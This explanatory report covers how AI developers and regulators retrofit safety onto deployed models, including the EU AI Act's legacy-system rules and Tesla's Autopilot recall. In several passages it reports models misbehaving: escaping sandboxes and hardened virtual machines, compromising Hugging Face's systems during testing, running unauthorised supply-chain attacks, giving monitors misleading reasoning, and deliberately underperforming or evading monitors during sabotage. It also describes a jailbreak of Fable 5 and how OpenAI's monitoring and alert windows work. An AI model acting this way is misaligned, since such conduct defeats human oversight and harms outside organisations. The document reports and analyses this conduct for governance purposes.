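OpenAI first responded to concerns about users in mental distress by changing which model answered them. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and the company was testing this by the end of the month. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the system could switch models for individual messages within a conversation and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley was replying to "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, an older model that many of them had deliberately chosen.

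Routing needs no new training, but it depends on having a model that already handles the subject well. OpenAI changed the default model itself on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Under the new written rule, the model should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. It should also respond safely and empathetically to signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Clinicians helped with the update by writing ideal answers for training and testing, analysing the model's responses and rating their safety.

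OpenAI estimated how much undesired responses fell in real traffic, ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per subject, and had psychiatrists and psychologists compare over 1,800 responses from different models. The table shows the reduction on each measure. The automated column is calculated from the before-and-after scores in the first section.

| Subject | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
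|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

In all three subjects, the clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests or traffic figures showed. The clinicians used GPT-4o as the baseline, so their column measures a slightly different change from the other two. But the automated tests may also overstate the improvement, because they score answers against the same detailed guides that OpenAI used to train the model. The traffic figure for self-harm includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time, so not all of that improvement came from the new weights. By the clinicians' ratings, the updated model still gave about half to three-fifths as many undesired responses as GPT-4o.

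Long conversations were a particular weakness, because signs of risk can be spread over many messages. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It later added safety summaries, which help the model recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries in everyday chats. That suggests little loss of usefulness, though the summaries so far cover only self-harm and harm to others.

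### Withdrawing GPT-4o

Restoring an earlier version is faster than repairing the current one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It restored the previous version within days. Going back works when the update caused the problem, but it rarely helps with a new, stricter rule, because the developer trained the earlier version to the old standard too. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company may have to withdraw several versions at once if it can't tell whether an older one has the same fault.

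Removing GPT-4o altogether was harder. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected. Many preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some described it as a companion. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

O'Brien and colleagues had expected companies to hesitate to withdraw models that other businesses depended on, but much of the resistance to withdrawing GPT-4o came from users' personal attachment to it. Suddenly withdrawing a model to comply with a rule about emotional reliance may most hurt the people the rule is meant to protect, and a capability test wouldn't measure that harm.

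### Fable 5: from shutdown to a new filter

Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. The model had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model.

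The order restricted certain users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, which it blocks in more than 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed the change.

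Anthropic took less than three weeks to block 99% of attempts, which is the hundredfold reduction that the hypothetical chatbot needs. But the figure covers one known technique that the company had specifically trained the classifier to catch, so it is weak evidence about techniques nobody has reported yet. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more in its announcement.

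Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who slipped slightly past the cut-off would still be far from anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic thinks the Amazon technique got only as far as this margin. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

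Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass shouldn't justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Since no company can prevent every jailbreak, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. This objection is strong against a permanent recall but weaker against a brief suspension, because a government with one example of a bypass may not be able to tell immediately whether it is narrow or part of a broader weakness.

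Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the framework, which would let a company and a government agree on a proportionate response before the next dispute.

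### Thresholds set in advance

Companies have tried to make decisions about tightening safeguards less improvised by setting capability thresholds. Reaching a threshold can trigger stricter safeguards even if the model has caused no harm.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI therefore decides both whether a model has reached either level and whether its safeguards are enough.

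Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, originally worked in a similar way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the first version paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

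In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for the launch of Claude Opus 4. The standard added protection against theft of the weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

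Anthropic's policy at the time also covered what to do if a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. The company could use quicker interim measures, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on a subject to a less capable model. If those didn't reduce the risk enough, it would replace the model with one below the threshold. Fable 5 later went through much the same steps in reverse, although a government order triggered them.

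Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. It relies on regular risk reports, which cover models already in use and can go to external reviewers. By May the policy had reached version 3.3. Regular reports can cover dangers that emerge long after launch, which a single test before release can't. But they leave more to judgement than a rule that ties a specific capability to a specific safeguard.

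### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model's cyber capability is Critical if it meets either of two tests. One is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and building working exploits for them without human help. The other is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold after it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

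The stricter requirement came late in Astra's development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but on 7 August OpenAI decided Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training while the company isolated its research systems and expanded its monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

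Astra launched on 3 September with several of the restrictions in O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and other defenders were to get access later. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cuts failures about fivefold before any classifier intervenes.

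OpenAI also began monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), this copies the layered system that monitors its internal traffic. OpenAI put the computing needed for internal monitoring at about 20% of the computing being monitored, far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's latest classifiers add. The monitors have a harder task because they must judge long sequences of actions.

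Internally, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour may be enough to interrupt a complicated break-in, but some attacks would be over by then. The monitors on public use can stop a task automatically, but they sometimes stop legitimate work too, and ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before it continues. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

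AISI later produced independent evidence for the rating. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results from December.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
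|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI also stresses that it switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

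Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran another outside test using real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Whether this result falls short of Critical depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they have to be.

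OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, so AISI's result didn't move either into a stricter category. But it makes the safeguards more important, because without them a customer might be able to break into a well-defended network for a few hundred dollars.

OpenAI tested whether models given very difficult hacking tasks would attack nearby decoy targets instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other programs rely on. Both findings can be true, since a model may avoid one kind of unauthorised attack but still carry out another. They are a good reason not to judge a retrofit by a single test that the developer designed.

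### Cutting off the internet

A developer can also restrict what a model can reach during testing. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension required no training and didn't depend on Claude recognising that a website was real, but it made the tests less realistic because many ordinary tasks involve the internet.

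OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published two weeks later, describes a similar step: an offline environment for training and testing its models. The company then had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Finding these gaps in a test is much better than finding them in an incident, but even disconnecting models this capable takes repeated testing.

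### Are the strongest models safe enough to release?

By late 2026, some people inside the leading companies doubted that any of these measures would be enough for the next models. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

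The employees base their case on two trends. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at earning rewards by getting around safeguards. More advanced models show less of their reasoning, and sources said some had produced misleading reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a model can deceive its monitors, a developer can't rely on monitoring to check whether a retrofit has worked.

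Some insiders think these problems can be fixed. Others want companies to stop training new models, and several employees told Axios that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model so that it could improve security first.

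The sources are anonymous and the models unreleased, so outsiders can't check how severe the problems are. The published evidence on Astra is mixed. OpenAI found that when testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage. This fits the employees' warning. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards, which it then judged sufficient for release.

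One proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would prevent most misuse by customers, and the company would never have to withdraw a model from people who depend on it. But the model could still cause harm by itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic likewise told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding models would also deny their benefits to outsiders, including defenders who need strong models to find weaknesses in their own systems.

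Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep their models in-house but sell products built on them for business, science or mathematics. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, this restricts a model's uses instead of shutting it down. A company could start with a few narrow uses and add more as the evidence improved, which is easier than taking a general-purpose model away from customers later.

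## What does the law require of AI systems already on the market?

AI companies chose most of the restrictions in the previous section themselves. When a legislature sets a stricter safety requirement, it has to decide what happens to the systems people already use. It can exempt them, give their developers a deadline to comply, or apply the new rule to old and new systems from the same day.

Exempting existing systems avoids disruption and costs developers nothing, but the risks remain for as long as those systems are in use. A deadline gives developers time for a retrofit, and a developer that can't make one work has to withdraw the system. Applying the rule to all systems immediately makes sense when a practice is so harmful that the legislature would rather lose a product than wait for developers to fix it.

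The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses all of these approaches for different systems. Most of its rules for legacy systems are in Article 111. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended that article in July.

| Legacy system | Treatment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any system that does something the Act bans | Same rule as for new systems | 2 February 2025 for the original bans, 2 December 2026 for two later ones |
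| Generator of synthetic text, images, audio or video, on sale before 2 August 2026 | Deadline for marking its output | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose model, on sale before 2 August 2025 | Deadline | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Deadline | 2 August 2030 |
| AI component of the EU's large border, visa and police databases, in place before 2 August 2027 | Deadline | 31 December 2030 |
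| Any other high-risk system, such as a private employer's hiring software | Exempt until its design changes significantly | None |

### Bans and the marking deadline

The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring also apply to AI systems already on the market. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, one on sexual images of real people made without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material. The EU had published the final text more than four months earlier, so there was time to comply.

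Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names, also have to mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it. They had to do this from the start for generators that went on sale from 2 August 2026, and got four extra months for older ones. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the four-month extension as a last-minute compromise. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed six months, and the European Parliament wanted three.

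Such a short deadline is realistic partly because marking can be easy to retrofit. A company that hosts an image generator can add the mark after the model has produced the image, without changing the weights. Marking text is harder, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can skip the marking.

### When an older general-purpose model need not be retrained

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Its provider must document the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

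A model's compliance deadline depends on when it reached the EU market, not on when the company trained it. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance if it still offers the model then. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, so it had to comply immediately. The difference was smaller in practice, because the Commission couldn't fine providers until August 2026.

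Some of these duties concern choices that a developer made years ago. Suppose a company trained a model in 2023 on text from millions of websites and kept only a partial record of the sites. Some authors had reserved their rights, but the company can no longer tell which of their texts it used. To remove those texts, the company would have to retrain the model or try to make it unlearn them.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't require providers to retrain models put on the market before August 2025, or to make them unlearn anything, if this isn't possible for actions already taken, if some information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data.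 The company in the example could keep offering its model, but it would have to publish what it doesn't know about the training data.

Disclosure does not help an author whose work is in the model, but the alternatives are weak. Full retraining is very expensive. Unlearning often leaves traces of the material it was meant to remove, so requiring it might produce models that only appear to comply.

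The concession also seems to be meant for past data collection, since the disclosures belong in documents about copyright and training data. It doesn't excuse a provider from reducing serious risks, such as help with weapons, and filters or refusal training can reduce those risks without full retraining. The European Commission can request such measures, have a model recalled, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which could exceed the cost of training a replacement. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so a court could interpret the Act more strictly.

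A provider can also improve an older model without losing the later deadline. Under the guidelines, a model remains the same model through anything its original provider does to it after the main training run, including fine-tuning. An earlier draft left open the possibility that fine-tuning would create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

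As a rough guide, customers who modify someone else's model become the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most retrofits, such as PolicyAlign's short fine-tuning run, take far less. Even above the threshold, the customer's duties cover only the modification.

Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every modified version of an older model should have the same later deadline as the original. The law firm thought it "farcical" for a minor adjustment to trigger duties that didn't yet apply to the original model. It also pointed out that a customer can't properly document changes to a model whose documentation isn't available. The one-third threshold largely resolves the concern about minor adjustments, but a customer whose changes exceed it may still lack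 the original developer's documents.

### A hiring system sold one month before the cut-off

The rules for high-risk systems are much more burdensome for a developer who improves an old product. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or as safety components in certain regulated products. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. They must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements.

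The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed sensitive purpose and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A system put on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

The European Union explains the exemption in recital 39 of the amending law (recitals are the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law). The exemption depends on the date the first unit of a type and model lawfully went on sale. The provider can keep selling units after the cut-off, with no extra duties or certificates, as long as the design stays the same.

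Suppose a company first sells a hiring system in November 2027, and a competitor first sells an almost identical one in January 2028.

| Situation | First sold in November 2027 | First sold in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A private employer buys it in 2029, with its design unchanged | No high-risk duties | Full duties |
| The provider intends it for public authorities | Full duties by 2 August 2030 | Full duties from the start |
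| The provider changes its design significantly in 2029 | Full duties from then on | Full duties, and a new conformity assessment if the original one didn't cover the change |

A single sale in November 2027 could therefore exempt thousands of copies sold in the 2030s. The recital's wording suits physical products, which come in units, better than software on the provider's own servers. If every customer uses the same hosted system, it isn't clear what would count as a further unit.

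Suppose that in 2029 the provider of the November system finds that the system ranks older applicants too low. Replacing the underlying model would fix the problem, but the recital refers to "any significant change to the design" and makes no exception for changes that improve safety. If the replacement counts as significant, the provider has to meet all the high-risk requirements.

If the repair costs R and full compliance costs C, a provider thinking only of its own finances will make the repair when

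benefit > R + C,

whereas without the trigger it would make it when benefit > R. With an invented repair cost of €50,000 and a compliance cost of €200,000, a repair worth €100,000 to the provider would no longer be worth making. The provider might settle for a minor adjustment that leaves the exemption intact, even if it works less well. Affected applicants can still use other laws, such as those against age discrimination, but they have to discover the problem first.

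### What counts as a significant change?

Much depends on which changes are "significant", a term the Act doesn't define. Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act does define. A modification is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper written with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, examines this definition.

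CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would give the retailer the duties of a provider.

Ordinary updates are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups. It might lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the system's general-purpose model with a newer one. CERRE gives no firm answer for these cases, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidance. CERRE proposes that the guidance list the kinds of change that can alter a system's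 risks, including fine-tuning, unlearning, new filters and different safety thresholds. These cover most of the retrofits a developer would consider.

Read literally, a change that only makes a system safer still "affects" compliance, because the system now meets the requirements to a different degree. The EU's general guide to product rules supports a narrower reading. Its test is whether a change creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and it treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law applies a similar test of new or increased risks. On that approach, adding a stricter filter would probably count as maintenance. Replacing the underlying model would be less clear, because the new model could reduce one bias and introduce another.

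The definition is hard to apply to legacy systems because many will never have had a conformity assessment. Without one, there is no record of which changes the provider foresaw and there are no earlier tests to reuse. A cautious provider has a reason to leave an old system unchanged, in case a safety improvement counts as a significant change. The AI Office could remove much of this disincentive by stating that a change is not significant if it demonstrably reduces risk and adds no new risk.

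### Is the exemption a loophole?

*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported objections to the exemption in April, while the EU was still negotiating the amendment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole" and "a weak spot", and warned that it would encourage companies to sell their riskiest systems before the rules applied, because the rules place the most duties on those systems. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, pointed out that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

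The amendment exempted more systems by postponing the original cut-off of 2 August 2026 by 16 months for hiring systems and by two years for systems in regulated products. Any company close to finishing a product now has a good reason to sell at least one copy before the new date.

The EU delayed the requirements because the technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessments were late. Companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing what would count as proof, which would have raised their costs. The reasons for the exemption in recital 177 of the original Act include legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who use existing systems.

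These are good reasons to wait, but weaker reasons for a permanent exemption, because providers of old systems can also use the standards once they exist. Public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030, and the EU could have set the same date for private ones. That would have given providers more than two and a half years after the December 2027 cut-off and largely answered Lagodinsky's objection.

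The size of the loophole depends on how long providers can leave their systems unchanged. A hiring system built on a hosted general-purpose model will need a new model when the supplier retires the old one, and replacing it may end the exemption. A small program that runs on an employer's own computers could stay the same for a decade.

### The economics of sparing old products

In *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), the economist Robert Stavins examines environmental rules with this kind of exemption, which are stricter for newer cars, factories and power plants than for older ones. Such rules have some justification, because building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and changing the rules after someone has invested can seem unfair. But if only new products bear the cost of a rule, people keep the old ones for longer.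 Stavins argues that this makes protection more expensive in the long run and can cause more pollution than having no rule.

The same thing could happen with hiring software. Suppose an employer's old system wrongly rejects 100 applicants a year. A new one would wrongly reject 40, or 20 if it met the high-risk requirements. The new system would save the employer €10,000 a year and cost €8,000 more than the old one, so the employer would switch if there were no new rule. If compliance raises the extra cost to €12,000, the employer keeps the old system, and 100 applicants a year are wrongly rejected instead of 40.

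Other employers would gain enough from the new system to switch anyway. If a share s of them keep the old system because of the extra cost, the average number of wrongful rejections per employer is

100s + 20(1 − s) = 20 + 80s.

This is lower than 40 only if s is below 25%. If the rule covered old systems too, keeping an old system would no longer avoid the cost. These figures are invented, but they show that a strict rule for new systems can do harm if it leaves too many old ones in use.

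The number of exempt cars can only fall, because manufacturers stop making old models and the existing ones wear out. Under the first-unit rule, however, the number of exempt AI systems can grow, since copying software costs almost nothing. But AI also improves quickly, so an unchanged system may soon fall so far behind that customers replace it regardless of the rules.

US air pollution law has a trigger much like the EU's. Old power plants were exempt from the standards for new plants until their owners made a major modification. So an owner could avoid the stricter standards by putting off an upgrade, even one that would have made the plant more efficient. A provider with an exempt AI system has the same incentive to delay a repair.

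### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers reduce the burden of updates by including a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell an AI device. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later.

The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, and the results the updated software must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it approves both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

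For example, a plan for software that finds tumours on lung scans might allow retraining for a new brand of scanner. The updated software might have to find at least 92% of the tumours in scans the manufacturer had kept out of training, with no more false alarms than before. If it found only 90%, the manufacturer couldn't release the update under the plan.

The AI Act has a similar provision. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in the initial conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications. CERRE notes that providers can therefore choose how broadly to write that assessment. A provider could plan for lower limits by including a range of stricter cut-offs and the tests each would have to pass. Such a plan helps only if the new limit falls within that range, as with the control policies that Yao and colleagues trained for many limits.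 Changes made to meet a new written rule on a subject nobody foresaw would still need a fresh assessment.

Changes approved for one product can also affect others. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the alarm thresholds for monitoring patients after the operation. A planned update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the developers of the other two systems tested them with the old estimates. The monitoring system could start missing patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. The hospital would have to retest the three systems together, and a plan that covers only one product doesn't ensure that this happens.

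Neither arrangement helps much with the November hiring system, which went on sale before any conformity assessment was due. Advance approval works best for products whose developers plan for rule changes from the start.

### What US law asks of models in service

The main US law on frontier models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), was enacted in September 2025 and relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and publish evidence about it, and government bodies have the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

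California's SB 53, as enacted, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to inform the state, or 24 hours to inform an authority if people are in imminent danger. The law doesn't set a maximum violation rate for models in service or require any particular retrofit.

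A major retrofit can therefore require a new report in California too, but writing one is much less work than bringing an exempt system up to the EU's full requirements, so the developer has less reason to avoid the change. But a Californian developer whose old model has a known weakness can comply with the law by following its own framework, which may not be strict.

The first major test of California's SB 53 revealed a gap in its coverage of models still being tested. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, but it did so anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another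 organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

Federal measures have concentrated on new models. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a request for previews of powerful new models. The administration finished the testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders couldn't check whether it also covers later updates.

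Technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves at the end of September, according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). At about the same time, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The government can still restrict released models under a voluntary system. Ten days after the June order, its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic didn't have the years of notice that EU providers get about which date applies to their products.

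## What happened when regulators demanded fixes to products in use?

When a regulator demands that a company fix an AI product, the company usually designs the fix. The regulator has to judge whether the fix is good enough, often with less information than the company has. US regulators faced this problem with Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's cars. In early 2026, the chatbot Grok and its image generator raised a similar problem in Europe, and the EU responded with a new ban.

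### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which manages the car's speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but some stop paying attention. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes and concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA found Tesla's methods of keeping drivers attentive ineffective, which left a "critical safety gap".

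After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars, including every model with any version of Autopilot. A recall obliges a manufacturer to repair a safety defect for free, but the car doesn't always have to go to a garage. Tesla sent this repair as an over-the-air software update. NHTSA's letter to the company, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the update's five parts.

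| Problem | What the update changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that Autosteer has switched off | A new optional setting: if the driver overrides the steering by accident, cruise control switches off too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring in the first moments |
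| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

Most of these changes work like the runtime checks on software agents, except that they monitor the driver. They don't improve the car's steering or its ability to detect obstacles.

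Tesla added attention checks to Autosteer and kept the feature available on ordinary roads. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* explains that the company designed the basic version of Autosteer for controlled-access highways, and that the feature already cannot be switched on in some conditions. Tesla could have blocked it on ordinary roads as well, which would have prevented one kind of misuse completely but taken away something that many owners used every day.

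The update reached most cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 90% of them had it by the end of March 2024, 98% by the end of that year and 98.8% by the end of 2025. Only 1,858 more cars got the update in the final quarter of 2025, which left 23,728 without it. Few recalls that need a garage visit reach nearly as many cars, and no developer of an open-weight model could expect to update such a large share of copies. But the figures only count installations, and a car with the update could still crash in the same way as before.

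### Why NHTSA reopened the case

On 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars, the agency's preliminary tests, and owners' ability to decline or reverse part of the fix.

There had been 20 such crashes, and they fell into the three types NHTSA had identified before the recall. The table compares them with the 467 crashes the agency had sorted in its earlier investigation. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) summarises that investigation.

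| Type of crash | Before the recall | In cars with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
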